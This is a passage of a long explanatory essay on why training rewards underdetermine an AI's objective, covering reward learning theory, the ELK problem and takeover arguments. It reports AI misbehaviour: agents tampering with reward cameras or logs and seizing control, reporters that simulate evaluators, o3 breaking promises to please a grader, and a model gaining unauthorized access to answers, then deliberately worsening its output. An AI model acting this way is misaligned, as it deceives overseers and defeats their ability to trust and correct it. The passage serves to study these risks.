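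In the maze, always walking to the door loses 0.590 if the reward was for being red, and always walking to the key loses 0.729 if it was for being a door. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means walking to the door with a probability of about 55% and to the key otherwise. The expected loss is then at most 0.326 under any of the four rules. They also note that if the task is to name a reward instead of a policy, the safest answer may be one that doesn't fit the feedback. Filling both gaps with 0.5 gives a smaller worst-case distance to the four rules than choosing any one of them, even though 0.5 was never a possible reward.

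### Counting extensions

The same count works for any number of gaps. If a reward can take $k$ values and $m$ cases never came up in training, there are $k$ choices for the first missing case, $k$ for the next, and so on, which makes

$$\underbrace{k\cdot k\cdots k}_{m} = k^m$$

extensions. Two values and two gaps give the four rules above. Ratings from 0 to 10 and only twenty unrated cases already give $11^{20}$, or about $7\times10^{20}$. For the small colour pictures in the example of cats and dogs, $m$ itself is beyond imagining: with 256 levels for each of the 30,000 numbers, there are about $10^{72{,}000}$ possible pictures.

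One new example fixes one value and leaves $k^{m-1}$ extensions. A reward of 1 at a single blue door would eliminate two of the four extensions, "red" and "both". A new rating on the scale from 0 to 10 eliminates ten elevenths of the extensions, but every combination of values for the other cases remains. For any case still missing, each possible value still occurs in exactly one in $k$ of the remaining extensions, so by this count a thousand rated answers don't help predict the next rating.

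Developers can identify the objective much faster if they can list the candidates beforehand. If the reward must depend on colour alone or on shape alone, only "door" and "red" remain, and the reward for a single blue door shows which is correct. With 1,000 candidates, ten examples can be enough if each one rules out half of those remaining. But developers need some basis for the list other than the training rewards, which fit the omitted candidates equally well.

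The count also treats two reward functions as different even when the same behavior is optimal under both. For example, doubling every reward in the maze gives a new reward function but doesn't change what an optimal agent would do. Research on reward learning has worked out which differences leave optimal behavior unchanged, and under what conditions.

### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for the reward that explains it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

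$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0$$

$R$ lists the reward of each state. $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states if the agent follows its policy, and $P_a$ contains the same probabilities if it takes action $a$. The factor $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The inequality means that the agent can't gain by departing from its policy for one step.

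Suppose an agent can stay in its current room or cross to the other, and it always crosses from A to B and stays there. This behaviour is optimal exactly when $R(B)\ge R(A)$, so it fits rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, or 0 and 100. It also fits rewards of 5 for both, because every policy is optimal if all states are equally good. Ng and Russell call the existence of so many solutions degeneracy. To choose among them, they use heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a single answer by adding a preference that doesn't come from the behaviour.

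Amin and Singh argue that part of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment, so an observer doesn't need to tell them apart. They call this representational unidentifiability, and include in it the constant reward, which is always among the candidates. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious, because the two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in others.

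In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen its path. The agent's behavior in the first maze fits both explanations. By moving the walls, the observer learns that the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and no other squares are rewarding, the reward at y must be at least $0.9^{7}$, or about 48%, of the reward at x.

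An observer who could set up any environment on the same states could estimate the agent's rewards from just a few. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose within many pairs of states at once, so that each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. They find the worst state the same way, then offer the agent, at every other state, a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, they locate that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For $d$ states and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the number of environments grows as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, they need fewer than thirty.

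Observing an agent in one environment can leave much of its reward undetermined. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1, and the rest nothing. They tried a hundred mazes, one at a time, with various settings of the standard heuristic. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5 on average. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents whose choices are somewhat random. They find that one environment doesn't identify the reward, but demonstrations from sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, identify it up to a constant.

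These results help less with the blue door than they seem to. They recover the reward that explains an agent's choices, which may not be the reward that trained it. They also assume that the agent is optimal for some fixed reward, but a trained network may behave so inconsistently that only a constant reward fits everything it does. Most importantly, varied environments remove the ambiguity by adding new situations to the observed ones, so a developer who has shown the evaluators a blue door no longer needs to extend the objective to cover it.

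### Differences that stay harmless and differences that don't

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to alter rewards that never changes which policies are optimal. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add the discounted difference in potential to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

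Over a path from $s_0$ to $s_n$, the additions nearly all cancel, since each state in between contributes its potential once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the path ends in a state with potential 0, its return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever route the agent took. With a potential of 0.5 at the start of the test maze, the return for the door under "either" falls from 0.729 to 0.229 and the return for the key from 0.590 to 0.090. The door's return is still higher by 0.139. The cancellation doesn't depend on how likely any step is, so potential shaping stays harmless if the floor gets slippery or the walls move. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe in this way without further assumptions about the environment.

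Shaping also adds a twist to the argument about identical updates. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that follows an action. One agent receives the shaped rewards. The other receives the plain rewards, but its Q-values start out higher by $\Phi(s)$. The error that drives learning is the same for both:

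$$R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a')-Q(s,a) \;=\; R+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

The agents therefore make the same updates throughout training. Two rewards that differ at almost every step can produce the same learning if the agents' starting points offset the difference.

Other changes to the rewards preserve the best choice only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for those states average 1, and so do rewards of 2 and 0. If the probability of the first state rises to 90%, the first pair still averages 1 but the second averages 1.8. An alternative action with a guaranteed reward of 1.5 is therefore the better choice under both pairs in the original environment, but only under the first pair in the new one.

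Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this $S'$-redistribution, because it moves reward between successor states and preserves the average. They prove that it can give an action practically any average reward in a new environment. With two outcomes, the rewards $a$ and $b$ must satisfy $0.5a+0.5b=1$ to fit the original environment. For the action to be worth $-100$ in the new one, they must also satisfy $0.9a+0.1b=-100$. The solution is $a=-125.25$ and $b=127.25$, and any other target has a solution too. If the learning data reveal only the averages, then the learned reward of an action is essentially unconstrained wherever the odds have changed.

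A training program that pays out a reward after each step does distinguish (1, 1) from (2, 0), because it pays different amounts. The trouble arises when a reward has to be inferred from choices or demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave open even in unlimited quantities:

| Data | What they leave open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Exact Q-values | Redistribution between successor states |
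| All optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by an agent that errs more often when errors cost less | Potential shaping, redistribution, and all rewards for steps the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and all rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

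Noise in the comparisons helps us estimate how much better one episode is than another. In the usual model, a judge prefers an episode whose return is higher by 1 about 73% of the time, and one whose return is higher by 3 about 95% of the time, so we can infer the size of the difference from how often the judge errs. If the judge never erred, we could learn only which episode was better. This inference depends on the mistakes following the model's exact formula, which human mistakes probably don't.

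The ambiguity is harmless for many uses. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these data sources determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because an agent can't work out which gambles to take from the order of outcomes alone. The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes, for instance from a simulator to real streets.

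### Means mistaken for ends

The table assumes that the learning algorithm has the right model of how people choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens if that model is wrong. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and care about health. An assistant that wrongly assumes the person enjoys vegetables will serve more of them instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

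They reduce the problem to three states. The agent usually waits in a common state worth 0. Each attempt to move from there to a middle state, worth $-1$, succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the middle state the agent can move to a goal worth a large amount $M$, after which it returns to the common state. Let $M=20$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose a learned reward gives 1 at the middle state instead of $-1$, because people were pleased to see the agent get that far. By the learned reward, round trips earn about 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and earns $-1$ per step by the true reward, the worst possible result.

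Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of a state's long-run value into its reward, however small, leads to this outcome once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. They also show how standard methods produce this error. If people compare single steps taking into account what will follow, but the algorithm assumes that they judge only the reward collected so far, then with enough data the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant.

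Potential shaping and a reward that contains the value itself both put information about the future into the reward. Shaping rewards only the *change* in potential, so an agent that stands still gets nothing extra (with $\gamma=1$), and one that goes round in a circle loses whatever it gained. A reward that contains the value itself adds that value again at every step. Marklund and colleagues mention a simulated cyclist that earned reward for getting closer to its goal and learned to circle it indefinitely. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

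Evaluators can also be wrong about what they saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite a simulated robot hand that earned approval for hovering in front of a ball because it seemed, on video, to be grasping the ball. If we know what the evaluators believed, we can attribute their approval to grasping instead of hovering. But if no evaluator ever believed they were watching the hand hover, their feedback contains no information about hovering. Lang and Forré show that the resulting ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs together cover every combination of relevant features that can occur.

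### When the objective is known and behaviour still isn't

Even if everyone agrees on an agent's objective, that may not determine what the agent does in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that chooses actions using a world model, a representation of what causes what. They assume the agent knows the exact effect of every decision in its training environment and always picks the decision it expects to work best.

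Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. An outcome of 1 means the patient does well. Blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, also matters. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can see the types. After training, a clinic wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. Here are the outcomes for treatments 0 and 1, in that order, under two possible world models:

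| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training, both models | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, but at the new clinic an AI with model A gives treatment 1 and an AI with model B gives treatment 0. The goal is the same in both cases, including what counts as a good outcome.

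The table also shows how far the data constrain the AI. Types 1 and 4 already had a blood pressure of 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them, and together they put treatment 1 ahead by 0.2 in the overall average. The other three types make up 60% of the patients, and the training data contain no information about how they would do with a blood pressure of 1. They could shift the comparison by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the advantage the AI assigns to treatment 1 lies between $-0.4$ and $0.8$. An observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the known advantage were larger than the share of patients about whom nothing is known. Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are exact, meaning that wherever they fail to exclude a decision, some world model fits all the data and favours that decision.

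Data from several environments tighten the bounds. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no decision can be ruled out. If its knowledge of the training environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, the lower limit for treatment 1 drops from $-0.4$ to $-0.55$.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has come to pursue a proxy, something correlated with the intended outcome. If the proxy registers success in at least 90% of the cases where a patient does well by the intended measure, the lower limit for treatment 1 is $-0.64$. Without any assumption about how the proxy relates to the outcome, the limit falls to $-1$, and the observer has learned nothing. Uncertainty about what the agent is after therefore adds to uncertainty about what it believes about the world, and rewards from the training environment may leave both open.

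### Why the count isn't a forecast

The $k^m$ extensions are not equally likely results of training. If training picked at random among all the labellings that fit the training labels, a classifier of cats and dogs would be right about half the time on pictures it hadn't seen, and real classifiers do far better. Nearly all the extensions label similar pictures inconsistently, calling one spaniel a cat and a nearly identical one a dog, and learning methods seldom produce them.

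In their mathematical work on reward learning, Skalse and colleagues also observe that if the states an agent can reach in deployment are very different from those in training, the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias. We can measure that bias by experiment, but we can't infer it from the number of extensions, because it is a property of the learning method. In the maze with the blue door and the red key, four rules fit the training rewards whether a method produces agents that go for the door in 99 runs out of 100 or agents that go for the key in 99 out of 100.

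## Does a reward stand for the outcome, the judgement or the score?

A developer who worries about blue doors can put some into the training mazes and reward the model for reaching them. Another ambiguity is harder to remove because it comes from how any reward reaches a model. Something happens in the world, an evaluator judges it, and a computer records a number, which the training algorithm uses to update the model. As long as the evaluator judges correctly and the computer works, good outcomes, favourable judgements and high numbers occur together. The same rewards then fit a model that aims at good outcomes, one that aims at approval and one that aims at high numbers.

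Suppose a model writes code, an engineer reviews it, and a program logs a 1 if the engineer approves and a 0 otherwise:

| Case | Does the code work? | Does the engineer approve? | Recorded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary working code | yes | yes | 1 |
| Ordinary faulty code | no | no | 0 |
| Code with a fault that the engineer misses | no | yes | 1 |
| Faulty code, after which the model edits the log | no | no | 1 |

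Training that contains only the upper two rows can't distinguish between the three readings. On the farm where captive programmers merge useless print statements, the recorded score matches neither the outcome nor the programmers' real opinion.

Adding the lower rows to training doesn't help show that rewards stand for outcomes or judgements. If the engineer misses a fault, the model gets a 1 for code that doesn't work, which counts against the reading on which rewards stand for outcomes. If the model successfully edits the log even once, the resulting 1 also counts against the reading on which they stand for judgements. Nothing in training could count against the reading on which they stand for the recorded number, because that number is all the training algorithm receives.

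### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask what a very capable agent would conclude from such rewards. They set aside the difficulty of measuring what people want by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect that reward.

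Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent can explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera records. Both models fit every past reward because nothing has yet come between the box and the camera. Other models could equate the reward with a number elsewhere on the same path, such as the one sent down the wire behind the camera.

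The agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1. It could have foreseen that no such test would favour the distal model, since every reward reaches it through the camera. It may even conclude that sending the reward was what pleased people all along, and as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

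Whether the test is worth running depends on how plausible the agent finds the proximal model and how far ahead it plans. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.6, while a sheet of paper would bring a reward of 1 at every step if the proximal model were right. If the agent gives that model a probability $p$ and has $N$ steps ahead of it, the expected gain from finding out is about $0.4\,pN$. With $p = 0.001$ and a million steps, the gain is 400, far more than the reward the agent could lose by running the test. With $p$ at one in a billion and only five steps that matter, the gain is $2\times10^{-9}$, and the agent does better to skip the test and keep working.

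An agent that has adopted the proximal model, and plans for the long term, has a reason to keep people from taking the paper away or switching it off. Cohen argues that the surest way to protect the reward is to take control of everything that could interfere with it, with disastrous results for people. The argument needs six assumptions:

| Assumption | Exceptions and objections |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do | Critics deny that trained agents need to aim at reward at all |
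| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Cohen has designed an agent for which this fails |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the distal model | Cohen expects this to fail for an agent that only plays chess |
| It can test the two models cheaply | This fails for agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| With a rich enough range of actions, seizing control of the reward is probably possible | One of the interviewers objects that taking over the world has proved very hard |
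| A very advanced agent beats a weaker opponent in any game it is possible to win | Cohen finds this clear; the interviewers ask about rival agents of equal strength, which he expects to cooperate with each other |

The most principled objection is to the assumption about hypotheses, and it concerns whether models come to seek reward at all. Cohen defends the assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, fifty times each. The agent can't do well unless it treats the score as evidence about what it should be doing, and Cohen counts treating an observation that way as pursuing reward. He grants that a narrowly trained agent may play to win instead of pursuing reward.

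The assumption about bias is the most important one for the meaning of the reward. "I get a reward when I win at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a planet with a computer that simulates chess games, so a chess agent might never give the longer one much weight. An agent that works in the real world needs to model computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent the sheet of paper during training, with a signal that this reward doesn't count. Cohen replies that the agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, on which the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. He thinks that many such complications might eventually make the distal model the simpler one, and would like to see research on this.

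The argument establishes the ambiguity more firmly than the catastrophe. The two models fit the same rewards even if the later assumptions are wrong. But the test with the paper requires an agent that keeps receiving rewards and learning from them. A language model whose training has ended may never receive another reward, in which case both hypotheses remain possible and the model's biases determine what it does.

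### An honest reporter and a simulated judge

A tamper-proof channel would still carry the evaluator's judgement, which can be wrong about the outcome. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI predicts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, a reward model learns from their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best. A video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

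The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in its computation. The obvious plan is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label the answers only where they are confident about what happened, so developers would train the reporter on simple break-ins and hope that it still answers honestly about complicated ones.

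Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that fit this training equally well. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. On simple break-ins the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When the AI tampers in a way that nobody could notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there.

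Errors in the labels favour the simulator. If people mislabel 3 videos out of 1,000, a perfect translator disagrees with three labels and a perfect simulator with none. More cameras and more attentive judges would make errors rarer, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on these measures, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor at once.

They say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find, and they look for a training strategy that has no plausible counterexample. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later review of proposals for solving the problem, shows how hard it can be to rule out counterexamples. One proposal was to favour reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend strongly on the predictor's internal state, as a translator's answers should. But a simulator can imitate this by using the internal state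 as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but still don't report what that state represents.

### Friedl and colleagues' theorems

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically. They represent the environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables include the agent's answer $D$ and a utility $U$, which stands for the training reward. An answer to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if it gives the actual value of $Y$, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. For example, a football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman may make a call that is honest but not truthful.

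Friedl and colleagues prove that, in almost all environments of a certain type, the two notions coincide for agents that are capable enough and observe enough to work out $Y$. Rewarding true answers therefore seems an easy way to obtain honesty, but it may not secure honesty outside training. In their example, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Every label in training is right, but the agent then has to assess code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" were both optimal in training, but they now lead to different answers.

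Their general definition covers any pair of goals. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of distributions available for training. The environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between $U$ and another utility $\tilde U$ if the same policies are optimal under both throughout training:

$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb E_{\sigma,\pi}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_\pi \mathbb E_{\sigma,\pi}[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S$$

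This condition is weaker than requiring two extensions of one reward, because $U$ and $\tilde U$ may take different values in training as long as they favour the same policies. The utility $\tilde U$ *substantially diverges* from $U$ if, on some distribution, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$. In this framework, an agent is a rule that picks a policy for each distribution, and it is *robustly capable* on $\mathcal S$ if it picks an optimal policy for every distribution in $\mathcal S$.

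Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on $\mathcal S$. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the strategy may output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly on every distribution. Its policies in training are optimal for $\tilde U$ and, because the environment is ambiguous, also for $U$, so the strategy may output this agent. On the distribution where the utilities diverge, the agent competently pursues $\tilde U$ but performs very badly according to $U$.

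The two theorems apply this to an evaluator who gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Mistakes are learnable when, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose that code using an unfamiliar library is correct 70% of the time, but the engineer accepts it only 40% of the time. The honest answer, "correct", is rewarded 40% of the time and "incorrect" 60%, so a capable agent answers "incorrect". Random slips do less harm. If the engineer judges this code properly but presses the wrong button one time in ten, "correct" is rewarded $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1 = 66\%$ of the time, so a capable agent still answers "correct".

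Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Matching the truth and matching the evaluator therefore have the same optimal policies in training, so the environment is ambiguous between them and Lemma 1 applies. A strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator would consider true. This is so no matter how many correct labels the training data contain.

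The result depends almost entirely on the word "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one, whatever agent training starts from. Assuming this about honest agents and evaluation simulators is nearly enough to prove the conclusion. Real learning methods have inductive biases, and the theorem wouldn't cover a method that developers knew to favour honest agents. The abstract states the result more broadly, for all feedback-based strategies that depend only on the agent's behaviour. But equal scores don't make training equally likely to produce either agent, as with the learning methods that go for the door in 99 runs out of 100.

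The theorem also rules out only certainty that training will avoid an evaluation simulator. It allows a strategy that produces one only once in a million runs, which a developer might find acceptable. To get certainty, developers would need something beyond scores for answers, such as feedback on the agent's internal computation, which can differ between two agents that give the same answers. Friedl and colleagues leave such methods to future work. They also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables and, for Theorem 5.1, that the agent's answer affects nothing that in turn affects its reward. The second assumption excludes an agent that edits the log, so the theorem covers the gap between outcome and judgement but not the recorded number.

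### Do current models treat the score as something separate?

These arguments don't settle which reading a real model learns, but evidence on that question has grown quickly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even ones. The model gives an even number.

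Examples like this are hard to interpret, since a model may recognise the conflict as a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, point out that awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed instead of what it read in the prompt. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks according to which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite one. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If $f$ is the style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

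$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses $f$. The opposition matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake.

During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed little. The same pattern appeared in an honesty test, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and the leadership as demanding honesty, and 9% of the time when the roles were reversed. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

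The method gives roughly the right answer where the answer is known. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The measurements mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also moved towards the grader. In one of them, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and in another it rose from 2 to 15.

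Reports from other developers support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately made its solution worse before submitting it because a perfect score might have aroused suspicion. Researchers found that Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, has internal representations that distinguish environments by how easily a model can exploit their scoring. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

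So at least some models represent the scoring process as distinct from the task, and act on the difference. The figures for o3 come from coding tasks and from versions of the model that no customer used. In a related experiment, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the model also came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as training went on. A reader noticed that the released o3 scored lower in this experiment than the training versions, probably because of the safety training it received in between. The experiment with documents doesn't separate the judgement from the recorded number, because the imaginary grader's preferences determine both. A model that accesses answers without authorization is closer to pursuing the number itself.

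A model that reasons about its reward can also be mistaken about it. Researchers at OpenAI describe a model that may correctly recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them.

### Which reward?

Suppose a model does pursue reward. That still doesn't specify a single goal, as Alex Mallen explains in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from January 2026. The model might pursue reward on the current episode, where an episode is a set of actions that share a reward. An episode needn't coincide with one conversation. If a model gets a separate reward for reporting its own mistakes, the report belongs to a different episode from the work. Alternatively, the model might pursue the return on its current action. In the basic form of policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly, the algorithm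 reinforces the action at step $t$ in proportion to

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The two goals coincide if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, because every action's return then equals that final reward. Training for language models commonly uses a single final reward. With rewards at several steps, Mallen calls reward on the episode ill-defined, so let us take it to be the plain sum. A model now has to repair a program, gets a reward after each of two steps, and trains with $\gamma = 0.5$:

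| First action | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Sum over the episode | Return on the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Careful repair | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

A model that pursues reward on the episode chooses the careful repair, and one that pursues the return on its action chooses the patch. If the same total rewards arrived only after the second step, the returns would be 2.5 for the patch and 4 for the repair, and both models would choose the repair.

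Mallen's remaining candidate is influence in deployment, where the model acts so that developers will select and use it, even when that means less reward. Suppose cheating would earn a reward of 10 but lead the developers to discard the model, while honest work would earn 7. A model that pursues reward would cheat, while one that pursues influence would work honestly. The reward value used in training can also differ from the one in the log. If a bug let the model overwrite the value used by the training algorithm while the log still showed a failure, a model that pursued the training value would exploit the bug, but one that pursued the logged value would have no reason to.

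There may be no reward in deployment. Mallen sees "genuine ambiguity" in what a reward-seeker does then. He thinks developers may well keep training such a model in deployment, and that even if they don't, it may act as though it were in training because it can't rule that out. Højmark and colleagues describe the approval that a reward-seeker was tracking as undefined when no grader is present. The model's own goal then needs an extension, just as the developers' objective did. The model might choose the answer its old grader would have approved, or the one that would earn the most reward if someone later used the conversation for training. If it counts every unrewarded action as worth 0, then every action is optimal, as it was for the agent that valued neither the blue door nor the red key.

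## What could make one extension the correct one?

A model that pursues reward needs a way to decide what counts as reward when none is given. Developers who want to judge the model have to decide what value their objective assigns in the same situations. They could simply choose, but a choice alone wouldn't make it right to extend the red-door rewards to blue doors and wrong to extend them to red keys. Five things might make one extension correct: the text of the reward program, what the designers intended, what the evaluators would say if asked, the simplest or most natural continuation of the training rewards, or what the training process selected for.

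### Plus and quus

Philosophers know this problem from arithmetic. Saul Kripke set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have answered 5, because the function you have always meant by "plus" is really "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

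All your past sums fit both functions. Kripke writes, in a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples". Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's, as it had struck him, and Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, cautions against treating the views he set out as Kripke's own.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 can be the correct answer to "What is 68 plus 57?" The sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whatever anybody means by "plus", but 125 is the right answer to the question only if "plus" means addition. The same distinction applies to a training objective that could be either "reached a door" or "reached something red". Nobody disputes the value each function assigns to reaching a blue door, only which function is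 the training objective.

Kripke's sceptic asks anyone who claims to have meant plus for a fact that makes it true that they meant plus and not quus. This fact must also show why they *ought* to answer 125, not just predict that they will. A standard for training objectives must likewise single out one extension and give us a reason to hold the model to it.

*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) studies how programs extrapolate to longer inputs and starts from Kripke's quus example. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to objective functions and model evaluation. The philosophers were writing about words, minds and animals. This report extrapolates from their work when it applies their arguments to doors, raters and pull requests below, unless it names a source for the application.

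### The text of the program

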